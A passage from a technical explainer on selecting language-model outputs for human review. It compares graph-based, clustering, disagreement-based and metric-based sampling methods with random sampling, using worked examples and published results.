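*p*(*v*, *u*) = cos(*v*, *u*) / Σ cos(*v*, *z*), summed over the *k* neighbours *z* of *v*

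If an output has three neighbours with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, its links have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The program marks the outputs in a proposed sample as active. Each newly active output gets one chance to activate each of its inactive neighbours, with a probability equal to the weight of the link. The spread stops when a round activates nothing new, and the sample's influence is the number of outputs activated. A greedy algorithm builds the sample by repeatedly adding the output that raises influence the most.

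If influence has diminishing returns, so that adding an output to a larger sample never helps more than adding it to a smaller one, this algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − (1 − 1/*m*)^*m* of the greatest possible influence for a budget of *m* outputs. That is about 64% for 18 outputs and 63% for 100. High influence in the graph doesn't guarantee that the sample is useful to read.

IDEAL and vote-k can choose different outputs from the same graph. In the eight-output case with *k* = 1, every output has a single link with a weight of 1, so the spread is certain. Starting from *a*, it reaches only *b*, for a total of two. Starting from *c*, *d* or *h*, it reaches *a* and then *b*, for a total of three, and starting from *g*, it reaches *e* and *f*, also for a total of three. With ties going to the earlier letter, IDEAL picks *c* and then *g*, neither of which had any votes. Vote-k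 favours outputs that many links point to, while IDEAL favours outputs whose links lead to many others, so an isolated output can be a good starting point. This example exaggerates the effect because real graphs have many links per output and the spread is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues criticise vote-k for the opposite fault, that its emphasis on diversity makes it choose outliers. Their evidence is thin, because it is a two-dimensional plot of five selected texts and such plots distort distances. The discount can push later picks towards the edges of the pool, but an output that no other output links to still ranks last. Su and colleagues measured diversity and representativeness on three datasets and found that vote-k's samples scored slightly higher than random ones on both. On one dataset, representativeness was 0.565 for vote-k and 0.558 for random samples, with a standard deviation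 of 0.007 between random samples.

### FastGAS

Before choosing any texts, *FastGAS* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) links each text to its ten nearest neighbours and splits the resulting graph into *K* parts of nearly equal size, cutting as few links as possible. Finding the best split is too slow for large graphs, so the program approximates it by merging nodes to make a much smaller graph, cutting that graph in two, and carrying the cut back to the full graph. It then splits each half in the same way until there are *K* parts.

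For a budget of *M*, FastGAS picks *M*/*K* texts from each part. It takes the text with the most links within the part, deletes that text and its links, and repeats. In the eight-output example with *k* = 1, splitting the graph into two equal parts means moving one of *a*'s neighbours, perhaps *h*, into the part with *e*, *f* and *g*. The outputs with the most links are still *a* and *e*, so FastGAS picks the same two outputs as vote-k.

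Requiring equal parts brings back a problem from clustering, because the number of parts can affect whether a small kind of output gets reviewed. If a program divides the pool of 1,000 into ten parts, the 20 outputs of kind D share a part with about 80 others. That part gets four of the 40 reviews, and all four may go to better-connected outputs of another kind. With 40 parts of 25, kind D could nearly fill one part and would probably get a review. FastGAS therefore loses one advantage of the graph, which is that nobody has to choose a number of groups. Chen and colleagues chose the best number of parts, *K*, for each task, which a team with no labels could not do.

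FastGAS's clearest advantage is speed. On one dataset, it took a few seconds to choose 18 texts, while vote-k took more than 30,000 seconds. Vote-k spends most of its time having the model answer every input, a step that fast vote-k skips.

### How the methods compared with random sampling

In all three papers, a program chose texts, took their labels from an existing dataset, and put the labelled texts in a language model's prompt. The researchers then scored the model's answers to new inputs, mostly by accuracy. The program usually chose either 18 texts, which all fit in one prompt, or 100, from which it retrieved those most similar to each new input to put in the prompt.

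Su and colleagues used ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting paraphrases and summarising news. The model was usually GPT-J, a small open model from 2021. Vote-k beat random sampling on all ten, by an average of 5.8 points with 18 examples and 5.2 points with 100. On three datasets they also compared other selection methods, with 100 examples each:

| Method | Commonsense | Sentiment | Dialogue |
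|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.2 | 44.2 | 47.2 |
| Facility location | 66.5 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| Farthest in total from earlier picks | 68.2 | 48.5 | 49.2 |
| Least confident first | 68.4 | 46.2 | 49.4 |
| Fast vote-k | 69.5 | 51.9 | 50.2 |
| Vote-k | 70.7 | 53.0 | 51.4 |

Vote-k's advantage shrank when Zhang and colleagues ran its official code on nine of the ten datasets. Its average gain over random sampling was about 1.7 points with 18 examples and 1.6 with 100. On the sentiment task with 100 examples, it scored 3.0 points below random sampling, whereas the original study had reported a gain of 8.8, although both studies used GPT-J. IDEAL's average gains over random sampling were 3.1 points with 18 examples and 3.6 with 100, and it came first in 17 of 18 comparisons.

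Each figure is an average of only three trials, and the scores from random sampling varied widely between trials. With 18 random examples, scores on paraphrase detection ranged from 39.8 to 68.8, so one more trial could have moved the average by several points. IDEAL's three scores ranged only from 62.5 to 63.7, so it was steadier than random sampling on this task, as k-means was in Chang and colleagues' study.

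Zhang and colleagues also compared the graph methods with k-means on three tasks, using 18 examples. K-means matched random sampling on one task and did worse on the other two, and they concluded that graph methods suit this problem better. Chen and colleagues found otherwise with a version of k-means that splits each cluster into smaller ones and takes the text at the centre of each. On average, it did better than vote-k with both 18 and 100 examples. It also beat IDEAL with 18 examples and tied with it at 100.

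A newer comparison is also less favourable to the graph methods. *VERB-ICL* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on six datasets in which a model must extract information from text or turn a question into a formal query. All the methods used GPT-4o-mini and the same retrieval system. The table shows average scores from both studies, by number of labelled examples.

| Method | Chen and colleagues, 18 | Chen and colleagues, 100 | Bai and colleagues, 16 | Bai and colleagues, 64 |
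|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.9 | 54.2 | 38.7 | 50.7 |
| k-means | 53.7 | 55.8 | 42.1 | 51.7 |
| Vote-k | 52.6 | 54.6 | 39.8 | 50.6 |
| IDEAL | 52.9 | 55.8 | 38.7 | 50.0 |
| FastGAS | 55.5 | 57.0 | – | – |
| Token-level coverage | – | – | 45.0 | 53.6 |

Bai and colleagues found that vote-k and IDEAL performed about as well as random sampling, and that k-means beat both. Vote-k and IDEAL did worse than random sampling when tested with the retrieval method their designers used. The methods ranked in the same order when Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison on two datasets with GPT-5.4-mini.

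FastGAS has the best averages in its own study, but Chen and colleagues tuned it for each task while keeping the published settings for vote-k and IDEAL. Their study is also not an independent check on vote-k, because several of their scores for vote-k and random sampling with 100 examples match Zhang and colleagues' to one decimal place. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the texts with the most links. This averaged 49.6 with 18 examples and 52.5 with 100, worse than random sampling in both cases, presumably because the most-linked texts tend to resemble one another.

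Two other studies give further reason for caution. Berger, Baumel and Stanovsky (2024), in *In-Context Learning on a Budget*, tested vote-k, clustering and random sampling on three word-labelling tasks and found that no method was consistently best. When GPT-4 had to find names in text, it reached 78% of the best known result with either vote-k or random sampling, and 75% with clustering. *Effective Demonstration Annotation for In-Context Learning via Language Model-Based Determinantal Point Process* (2024) tested budgets of up to 800 and found that vote-k's performance declined on one question-answering dataset. The suggested explanation is that vote-k chose noisy texts.

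### Covering words, or covering the hard cases

The method that did best in Bai and colleagues' comparison doesn't use a neighbour graph. It is facility location applied to tokens. For every token in the pool, the program finds the most similar token in any selected text, and it chooses texts that make the sum of these similarities as large as possible:

Σ over tokens *t* in the pool of max *t* · *t*′, over tokens *t*′ in the selected texts

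Each token has its own embedding, computed in context, so the same word can have different embeddings in different sentences. To save memory, the program keeps only a few tokens from each text. The full VERB-ICL method adds LLM-written notes about the model's mistakes, but the figures in the table are for the selection method alone.

The advantage may come from the tasks, which depend on short phrases that a single embedding of the whole text can fail to capture. Many faults in model outputs are just as small. A wrong dose in a long medical answer barely changes the embedding of the whole answer, but it changes the embeddings of the tokens around it. Token-level coverage is therefore worth trying in a review, although a wrong number may still have nearly the same embedding as the right one.

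*Which Examples to Annotate for In-Context Learning?* (2023) also uses a neighbour graph, but the sample only has to cover inputs that are hard for the model. The method, AdaICL, finds these inputs, draws a region of near neighbours around each one, and chooses the regions that together cover as many hard inputs as possible. After people label the chosen examples, the program checks again which inputs are hard. A review team could do something similar with outputs an LLM judge is unsure about, but this would not target the judge's confident mistakes.

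Neighbour graphs are also still used to select training data. *GRACE* (2026) updates the graph as a language model trains, so the selection can change with the model. *Efficient Coreset Selection via K-Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched the accuracy of slower selection methods while cutting selection time by a factor of 2.3 to 41.2 and peak memory to at most 7.5% of what those methods used. These savings would help with very large pools, but searching a few thousand outputs already takes little time or memory.

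### Whether the results carry over to human review

A prompted model and a human reviewer both have to learn about a large pool from a few items, so a sample that covers the pool well could help both. The similarity is closest when a team puts graded outputs in an LLM judge's prompt, because the judge is then doing in-context learning. There are several reasons to doubt that the results apply to reviewers who are writing criteria or looking for faults.

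The first is retrieval. With 100 labelled examples, the model saw only those most similar to the input, so it helped to have a suitable example somewhere in the set. When Su and colleagues gave the model random examples from the set instead, vote-k went from 5.5 points ahead to 0.7 behind on the commonsense task, and from 4.2 ahead to 8.2 behind on the dialogue task. It kept a one-point lead on sentiment. A reviewer writing general criteria reads the whole sample rather than retrieving the most relevant outputs for each new case. Retrieval can't explain everything, since vote-k also did well with 18 examples, when every prompt contained the full set.

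Unusual texts also have a different value in the two settings. When Su and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on 100 examples, vote-k did slightly worse than random sampling on both datasets they tried. After they removed the 10% of texts least similar to the rest before selecting, vote-k's scores rose from 53.5 to 59.6 on one dataset and from 55.6 to 60.4 on the other, beating random sampling on both. But doing the same before a review could remove every output of kind D.

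Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a method finds rare problems. If a kind of input makes up 2% of the test set, going from all wrong to all right on it adds two percentage points. A method could gain five points by choosing better examples of common inputs and still miss the rare kind altogether.

The closest use in evaluation is a method for shortening benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 61,000 prompts from 35 benchmarks, along with the scores of 18 recent models. They embedded each prompt together with its answer or grading information, then used facility location to choose 70 to 200 prompts whose scores would approximate the full results.

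With all the similarities included, a single pick resembles almost everything in the pool, and later picks seem to add very little. Yao and colleagues therefore kept only the *t* highest similarities for each prompt, which amounts to a nearest-neighbour graph with weighted links. They set

*t* = *αn*/*M*, rounded up

where *n* is the size of the pool, *M* is the budget and *α* is a setting they tuned. With *α* = 1, a pool of 1,000 and a budget of 40 give 25 links per output, so each pick has about its fair share of the pool to cover. By this formula, Su and colleagues' 150 links correspond to an *α* of 0.9 for 18 examples but 5 for 100. They had also run facility location with all the similarities included, which may be why it barely beat random sampling in their test.

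Facility location on this graph preserved the models' scores better than twelve other methods did. Methods that ranked prompts by a single score, such as difficulty, tended to take too many from one benchmark. This study is better evidence about evaluation than the in-context learning experiments, because its goal was to reproduce evaluation results. But the scores came from existing benchmarks, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice more faults or write better criteria. Yao and colleagues also tuned *α* using other models' scores, which a team starting its first review doesn't have.

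In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) selected up to 25 training documents to explain a model's output to human readers. Common strategies, such as showing the documents with the most influence on the output, often did worse than random selection, and a strategy that also considered coverage did better. However, the selections were scored by a mathematical measure of their relevance to the output. Schoenegger and Roth say that dedicated user studies would be needed to show whether the selections help people.

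A direct test would take fairly little work. Researchers could add vote-k, IDEAL and FastGAS to the test that Zouhar and colleagues ran on translations with existing human ratings. To test how well graph selection finds faults, they could use a pool in which people have already sorted the bad outputs by type, and count how many types appear in 40 graph-selected outputs and in many random samples of 40. Testing the effect on criteria would require new reviewers, with some reading a graph-selected sample and others a random one.

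A team that wants to try fast vote-k now should also choose some outputs for review at random. Except where there are ties, the outputs that fast vote-k leaves out had no chance of being selected, so its picks alone cannot give the failure rate of the whole pool. If the team reviews 25 graph-selected outputs and 15 random ones, the random ones can give an unbiased, though very imprecise, estimate of that rate.

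## Choosing outputs that show which model is better

Clustering and neighbour graphs spread a sample over the whole pool. A team that only needs to know which of two models is better can be more selective. Reviewers pick the better output in each pair or declare a tie, and identical outputs always tie.

Leaving out ties makes the better model easier to identify but exaggerates its lead. Suppose models X and Y have each answered the same 1,000 inputs, and reviewers would prefer X's output on 180, prefer Y's on 120 and call the other 700 ties. X therefore leads by 6 percentage points. A random sample of 40 inputs contains about 28 ties, so only about 12 comparisons decide which model wins. X wins about 71% of such samples, Y wins about 20%, and they are level in the rest. If the team could draw all 40 at random from the 300 inputs where reviewers have a preference, X would win about 89% of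 the time and Y about 6%, but X's average lead would be 20 points instead of its true 6.

Nobody knows which 300 inputs those are before the review. Many selection methods therefore choose inputs where the models' outputs differ in content, on the assumption that those outputs probably differ in quality too. This assumption is sometimes wrong, because two stories can both be good and have nothing in common.

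Model disagreement is a property of one input, while diversity is a property of the whole sample. Forty requests for poems might all produce strong disagreement, but the sample would have almost no diversity. Reviewers can also get a diverse sample, with requests on forty subjects, and learn nothing about which model is better because both models give the same answer to each request.

### DiffUse

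Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation*, introduced DiffUse, a method for choosing between two models. It works as follows:

1. Both models answer every input in the pool.
2. A program computes an embedding for each output.
3. For each input *x*, the program subtracts one embedding from the other: *d*(*x*) = *e*(A's output) − *e*(B's output).
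4. It clusters these differences with Ward's method, making as many clusters as there are reviews in the budget.
5. From each cluster it takes the input whose difference points most nearly in the same direction as the cluster's centre, and a reviewer compares the two outputs.
6. The model that wins more comparisons is the choice.

The subtraction removes much of what the two outputs have in common, including their subject. If embeddings had only two numbers, one for subject and one for level of detail, model A's output on a tax question might be at (9, 4) and B's at (9, 1). On a cooking question, they might be at (2, 5) and (2, 2). Both differences are (0, 3), so the two questions would go in the same cluster, of cases where A gives more detail. Real embeddings don't separate subject from style so neatly, but the same principle applies.

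The gain came from clustering the differences. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues clustered the embeddings of the inputs instead, the results did not consistently beat random sampling. Replacing Ward's method with another clustering algorithm, or changing how the program picked an input from each cluster, had little effect.

When two models give nearly the same output for an input, the difference between the outputs is close to zero. Such inputs tend to fall into one huge cluster, often containing more than half the pool, which gets a single review. Most reviews therefore go to inputs on which the outputs differ a lot, where the better model is more likely to win. Taking only the inputs with the largest differences gave inconsistent results, probably because it picked outliers and too many similar cases.

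### When to stop reviewing

A team doesn't know in advance how many reviews it will need. With Ward's method, it can start with five clusters and keep splitting them. At each split, the program picks a new input from each half and drops the label from the cluster that was split. Each split therefore requires up to two new reviews and increases the number of labels in use by one.

After each split, the program asks how often the leader would do this well by luck if it really won only half the pool. With *N* inputs in the pool, *n* labels in the count and *k* wins for the leader, the probability is

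*P* = Σ C(*N*/2, *j*) × C(*N*/2, *n* − *j*) / C(*N*, *n*), summed over *j* from *k* to *n*

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If the pool has 500 inputs and one model wins 8 of the first 10, *P* is 5.3%. Reviewing stops when *P* falls below a threshold set beforehand, such as 10% or 20%. If the budget runs out first, the result is inconclusive.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues call the rule a heuristic because its formula assumes a random sample, which DiffUse does not draw, so the threshold isn't a true error rate. Checking after every split also gives a run of chance results more opportunities to end the review early. Many ties make the rule more cautious, because each tie adds to *n* but not to *k*. In their experiments, the share of wrong verdicts stayed below the threshold on every dataset.

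### Where the saving of 75% comes from

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used stored outputs from HELM, a public benchmark of language models. The outputs came from 37 models, which make 666 pairs, and covered six sets of tasks, four in question answering and two in summarisation. In place of human reviewers, the experiments used an automatic metric that had already scored each output against a human-written answer, and they counted the output with the higher score as the preferred one. They ran each comparison ten times, each time treating 800 of the 1,000 available inputs as the pool.

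The table gives results for the stopping rule with a threshold of 20% and a limit of 200 labels. Runs that ended with neither the right nor the wrong winner were inconclusive.

| Dataset | Labels: DiffUse | Labels: random | Right / wrong winner: DiffUse | Right / wrong winner: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 29 | 119 | 90% / 4% | 43% / 1% |
| Natural Questions, source page given | 85 | 161 | 63% / 1% | 22% / under 1% |
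| QuAC | 87 | 129 | 58% / 8% | 36% / 4% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 16 | 22 | 87% / 12% | 80% / 17% |
| XSum | 44 | 59 | 79% / 7% | 72% / 6% |
| Natural Questions, no source page | 189 | 192 | 6% / under 1% | 4% / under 1% |

The advertised saving of "up to 75%" comes from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. The saving was between 25% and 47% on four other datasets and 1% on the last, where most models were too close to tell apart with 200 labels.

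DiffUse also picked the wrong model more often than random sampling did on NarrativeQA, partly because random sampling produced a winner in fewer than half the runs, mostly when one model was far ahead. When DiffUse picked the wrong model, the two models were usually close, with average gaps of 3 to 12 percentage points depending on the dataset, so the mistakes would do a team little harm.

Random sampling gets the winner's lead right on average. DiffUse exaggerates the lead, especially with few labels, for the same reason that X's lead grew from 6 points to 20 when the sample left out ties. This bias also makes DiffUse effective, because fewer samples put the loser ahead when estimates lean towards the true winner. A team can therefore use DiffUse to choose a model, but it should not publish the margin without correcting for how it chose the sample.

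Both models have to answer every prompt in the pool before selection starts. This is worthwhile when a human label costs much more than generating two outputs, as it usually does.

### Scoring inputs with automatic metrics

DiffUse compares two models at a time. Translation campaigns often rank a dozen or more, and Zouhar and colleagues designed selectors for this. Each selector scores every input, and people review the highest-scoring inputs. Most of the selectors use an automatic metric *q*(*x*, *m*), which estimates the quality of model *m*'s output on input *x*. In the table, *M* is the number of models and *q̄*(*x*) is the average of *q*(*x*, *m*) across them.

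| Selector | Score for input *x* | Inputs it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | −*q̄*(*x*) | Those on which models do badly |
| Metric variance | (1/*M*) Σ (*q*(*x*, *m*) − *q̄*(*x*))² | Those on which quality varies most between models |
| Metric consistency | Rank correlation between the models' scores on *x* and their total scores over the pool | Those that rank the models as the whole pool does |
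| Output diversity | −(1/*M*²) Σ sim(*m*₁'s output, *m*₂'s output), over all pairs | Those on which the outputs are least alike |

Zouhar and colleagues call disagreement between models "output diversity". Calculating it requires only the outputs and a similarity measure, such as the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

A further selector uses item response theory, which exam designers developed to find out which questions distinguish strong students from weak ones. It predicts a model's metric score on an input as

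*c* / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* the input's difficulty, *c* the highest achievable score, and *a* the input's power to discriminate between models. Take two models with abilities of −0.5 and 0.5 and an input with *b* = 0 and *c* = 1. If *a* is 1, their predicted scores are 0.38 and 0.62. If *a* is 4, they are 0.12 and 0.88, so the input separates the models much better. The selector ranks inputs by *a* × *b*, which favours inputs that are both discriminating and hard.

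Variance and consistency can choose quite different inputs. Suppose a metric ranks models P, Q and R in that order over the whole pool, and gives these scores on four inputs:

| Input | P | Q | R | Variance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.06 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.00007 | 1 |

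If people can review only two inputs, selecting by variance gives inputs 2 and 3. Selecting by consistency gives inputs 2 and 4, even though the outputs for input 4 are almost equally good, and leaves out input 3, the only one where the metric's scores contradict its overall ranking. A team that used consistency to check whether the metric ranks the models correctly would bias the check in the metric's favour.

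Consistency nevertheless did best when tested against real human ratings. Zouhar and colleagues calculated how much data each selector needed, as a share of what random sampling needed, to match the full set of ratings equally well. The summarisation figures come from a dataset of only 100 articles.

| Selector | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 85.0% | 73.7% |
| Metric variance | 81.0% | 82.8% |
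| Metric consistency | 71.4% | 70.6% |
| Output diversity | 76.8% | 88.7% |
| Item response theory | 87.2% | 99.5% |

On average, about 71 inputs chosen by consistency were as good as 100 random ones, but the gain is not guaranteed in any one comparison. On German-to-English translations from 2022, random sampling scored 80.2% on the measure of agreement with the full ratings, while the five selectors scored between 74.9% and 78.5%.

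All five selectors value a sample by adding up its inputs' scores, so they can choose near-duplicates. Zouhar and colleagues report that their attempts to account for diversity among the inputs did not improve the results. In their test, clustering the source texts did slightly better than random sampling but worse than selecting by consistency, variance or output diversity. For ranking models, covering many subjects evidently matters less than finding inputs that separate the models.

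Organisers sometimes have to choose inputs before any model has answered them. Zouhar and colleagues therefore trained a model on past campaigns to predict each selector's score from the source text alone. Selecting by predicted output diversity worked nearly as well as selecting by actual output diversity, and needed 78.7% as much data as random sampling. Selecting by predicted difficulty needed 106.9% as much.

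### A poor metric and slow inputs

The metric-based selectors depend on the quality of the metric. The main translation results used MetricX-23, one of the best available metrics, trained on human ratings. Selection with metrics that only match strings of text, such as BLEU, was no better than random sampling and sometimes worse. BERTScore, which compares embeddings and uses no human ratings, was good enough to help. Zouhar and colleagues recommend variance or consistency when a reliable metric exists, and output diversity when it doesn't.

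Even a good metric may fail to detect a mistake that one model often makes. The inputs where this happens then get no priority, so reviewers may never see the mistake, and the team won't find out that the metric misses it.

The number of inputs in a sample also doesn't show how long they take to judge. In one translation campaign, some three-word inputs took less than 10 seconds and some longer ones took more than three minutes. Inputs that are hard for models also tend to take people longer, so a sample of difficult inputs can take more time to review than a random sample of the same size. Zouhar and colleagues advise against selecting by difficulty, partly for this reason.

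To allow for cost, they estimated reviewing time from the length of the source text. A program then chose the inputs with the highest total score that fitted within a fixed amount of time:

maximise Σ *z*(*x*) × score(*x*), subject to Σ *z*(*x*) × cost(*x*) ≤ budget

Here *z*(*x*) is 1 if input *x* is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. This procedure raised agreement with the full ratings for every selector, to between 94.4% and 94.8%. It also raised the random baseline's agreement from 91.6% to 93.9%. That gain of 2.3 points was larger than any selector's advantage over random sampling, before or after the change. The procedure presumably favoured short inputs, so people could review more inputs in the same time. A team could get much of the benefit by reviewing more short inputs, as long as the models' ranking doesn't depend on the long ones.

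### Constrained active sampling

Unlike DiffUse, the method that Ruan and colleagues propose does not look for disagreement. Constrained active sampling tries to cover every level of quality, from inputs the models handle badly to inputs they handle well. People review the sample in rounds:

1. An automatic metric estimates the average quality of the outputs for each input, and the program sorts the inputs by this estimate.
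2. The program cuts the sorted list into equal groups, one for each review in the round, and provisionally takes the first input in each group.
3. If the outputs for that input share word pairs with outputs already in the sample, the program looks for a less repetitive input in the same group.
4. People score the outputs. A small statistical model then learns to predict their scores from eight automatic metrics, and the program uses its predictions to sort the remaining inputs for the next round.

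Ruan and colleagues tested it on 44 sets of human ratings, using five rounds that together covered half of each dataset. They measured agreement with the full ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The method averaged 0.83, and random sampling 0.68. If there are no ties, this means it put about 8.5% of the pairs of systems in the wrong order, compared with 16% for random sampling. It identified the best system in 93% of cases, against 76%. (The conclusion of the study gives the improvement in tau as 41%, but a rise from 0.68 to 0.83 is 22%.)

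The usual gain may be smaller. Ruan and colleagues chose five rounds using separate data, but they also tried other schedules on the 44 test sets. With six equal rounds, the average fell to 0.72, and every schedule with more or fewer than five rounds scored between 0.69 and 0.80. The method always picks the same sample from a given dataset, so each result comes from a single sample and some of the 0.83 may be luck.

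The advantage also varied with sample size. With 50 inputs, tau was 0.72 for constrained active sampling and 0.65 for random sampling, but with 100 inputs both were about 0.75. Zouhar and colleagues tested constrained active sampling on their translation data, where it scored 91.2%, slightly below random sampling's 91.6%. DiffUse scored 92.4%, although they had adapted it to many models by using the distances between outputs, which discards the direction of each difference.

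Working in rounds is also a practical obstacle, because someone has to collect the scores and update the statistical model before reviewers can continue. This is awkward when an outside firm runs the review or reviewers work at different times.

### Maximum discrepancy competition

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, search a very large pool for the inputs on which two models disagree most. For models *f* and *g*, the next input is the one that minimises

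sim(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) + *λ* × sim(*x*, *I*)

where *I* is the set of inputs already chosen for that pair. The first term favours model disagreement, the second favours diversity across the sample, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Without the second term, four of the ten writing tasks chosen for one comparison were about poetry. With it, nearly every task was of a different type.

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) extends this idea to reward models, which score other models' outputs. According to the paper, researchers had already used the idea to compare models that judge image quality or divide images into regions.

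Feng and colleagues compared eight models on science, mathematics, writing and coding, with a pool of 30,000 instructions for each. Eight models make 28 pairs. With ten instructions per pair, reviewers made 280 comparisons in each subject. The reviewers were 13 postgraduate volunteers, who chose the better output or declared a tie. Elo ratings, a system from chess, turned the results into a ranking. After each comparison, model *f*'s rating changes by

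*η* × (*w* − 1 / (1 + 10^((*s*_g − *s*_f)/*τ*)))

where *s*_f and *s*_g are the two ratings, and *w* is 1 for a win by *f*, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The fraction is the result expected from the current ratings, so beating a stronger model earns more. The settings *η* and *τ* fix the size of the steps and the scale. The top five models came out in the same order as on Chatbot Arena, a public website where a very large number of users compare models.

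The comparison with random sampling covered only seven models and one subject, mathematics, and used the models' accuracy on a standard test as the correct ranking. Of the 21 pairs of models, maximum discrepancy ranked one incorrectly and random sampling ranked three incorrectly. Two other selection methods, based on the probabilities the models assigned to words, got three and five wrong. Each method was tested on one sample, so the difference between one error and three is weak evidence that maximum discrepancy works better than random sampling.

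Selecting outputs can greatly widen the rating gaps between models. The best and worst models were 355 points apart with maximum discrepancy and 81 points apart with random sampling. On the usual chess scale, where *τ* is 400, the best model would beat the worst 89% of the time with maximum discrepancy and 61% of the time with random sampling.

Disagreement can also come from differences other than quality. Most of the chosen writing tasks were open-ended, such as writing a short story, and reviewers tended to prefer the longer reply. GPT-4-Turbo's replies averaged 455 words, while those from ChatGLM3-6B, which came last in writing, averaged 221. Reviewers declared a tie when both replies were good but different, or bad in different ways. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such ties add little to the ranking.

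In some pools, the inputs with the most disagreement favour the wrong model. Suppose models X and Y write similar replies to 900 of 1,000 inputs, with X's slightly better on 540 and Y's slightly better on 360. On the other 100, their replies are completely different, and Y's is better on 70. X wins the pool by 570 to 430, but Y will probably win on the ten inputs with the strongest disagreement, by about seven to three. Y might still be the right choice if its wins are large and X's are trivial, but a reviewer who only says which reply is better doesn't record how much better it is.

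The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, which would need 12,250 comparisons at ten per pair. Feng and colleagues suggest first using an LLM judge to produce a rough ranking, so that people compare only models ranked close to one another.

### Updating the choice after every label

Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, avoid spending reviews on models that are already out of the running. Their method, Select-LLM, keeps a probability for each candidate that it is the best for the task. At each step, it picks the input that minimises

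Σ *p*(*f*) × *p*(*g*) × sim(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)), summed over all pairs of models, each model's pairing with itself included

Disagreement between two models therefore counts for more if both still have a good chance of being best. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and two possible inputs. On input 1, the outputs of A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and C's output has a similarity of 0.2 to each. On input 2, the outputs of A and B have a similarity of 0.3, and C's output has a similarity of 0.6 to each.

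| Probabilities of A, B and C | Total for input 1 | Total for input 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.67 | Input 1 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.64 | Input 2 |

At the start, input 1 has the lower total because C differs so much from the others. Once C looks unlikely to win, the method chooses the input that separates A from B.

In this study, a label is a correct answer written by a person, and an automatic metric compares every model's output with it. One label therefore scores all the candidates at once. After each label, the probability of model *f* is proportional to

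exp(*f*'s total score so far / *τ*)

so the model with the highest total is always the favourite. A small *τ* makes the method concentrate on the leaders sooner. Durmazkeser and colleagues set *τ* without any human labels, by running trial selections in which a model's average similarity to the other models stood in for its score.

Tests of Select-LLM covered 23 datasets and 156 models in total, with 1,000 simulated pools per dataset. To find the best model in every pool, Select-LLM needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the best of five alternatives, which included random sampling. On most datasets, the strongest alternative was a simpler rule that picks the inputs on which the models agree least.

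A team with a small budget will stop well before Select-LLM always finds the best model, and Select-LLM did less well early on. On 6 of the 23 datasets, the simpler rule was ahead for up to the first 16% of the pool. Select-LLM's early mistakes could also be large. Durmazkeser and colleagues examined its results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at the point where it found the best model 70% of the time. In the worst 5% of runs, the model it chose scored at least 14.4% below the best one, compared with 2.4% for random sampling with the same number of labels. By the time Select-LLM found the best model 80% of the time, its figure had fallen to 2.2%.

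The study did not test human preferences or LLM judges. Both are less consistent than a metric that compares outputs with a correct answer, and a few unreliable labels at the start could lead the method to neglect the best model.

### When random sampling is good enough

The advantage of careful selection usually shrinks as the sample grows. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) measured the smallest gap between two models that a subset of questions could detect reliably. With ten random questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, that gap was 20 percentage points. With ten questions chosen by tinyBenchmarks, a method based on item response theory, it was 12.5 points. With 500 questions, it was 2 points for both methods. Two good models will rarely be 12.5 points apart, so even ten selected questions will usually be too few to choose between them reliably.

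Random sampling also does well when the team only wants to know which model is best. In Zouhar and colleagues' translation data, the best model in a random sample matched the best model in the full ratings 94.6% of the time, and selecting outputs by metric consistency raised this to 96.4%. The selectors gave worse estimates of the models' actual scores, with average errors of 0.028 to 0.055, compared with 0.008 for random sampling.

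Whether selection is worthwhile depends largely on how much time the reviews take. If each review takes five minutes, cutting 100 reviews to 71 saves less than two and a half hours, and setting up and checking the selection could easily take longer. If doctors are to make 2,000 comparisons at 15 minutes each, the same percentage cut would save more than 140 hours. Selection is most useful when the outputs already exist, reviewing takes a lot of time, and the models are close enough in quality that a small random sample would often pick the wrong one. If hundreds of labels can't separate the models, the team may as well choose by price or speed.

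Reviewers can also use labels from a random sample to estimate each model's failure rate, check an LLM judge and see what typical outputs look like. Inputs chosen because the models disagree on them are less suitable for all three purposes. Choosing inputs this way also misses any fault that the models share, because two identical wrong answers show no disagreement.

A team can improve on random sampling without distorting the margin by recording a tie wherever the outputs are identical and sampling at random from the remaining inputs. Suppose X and Y, from the first example, gave identical outputs on 500 of the 1,000 inputs. A random 40 from the other 500 would contain about 24 with a preference, twice as many as before, and X would win about 82% of the time instead of 71%. X's lead in the sample would average 12 points, which the team would multiply by one half, the share of inputs with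 different outputs, to get the true lead of 6 points. This works best for short answers, since two models seldom write the same long reply.

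## Choosing outputs that may reveal unknown failures

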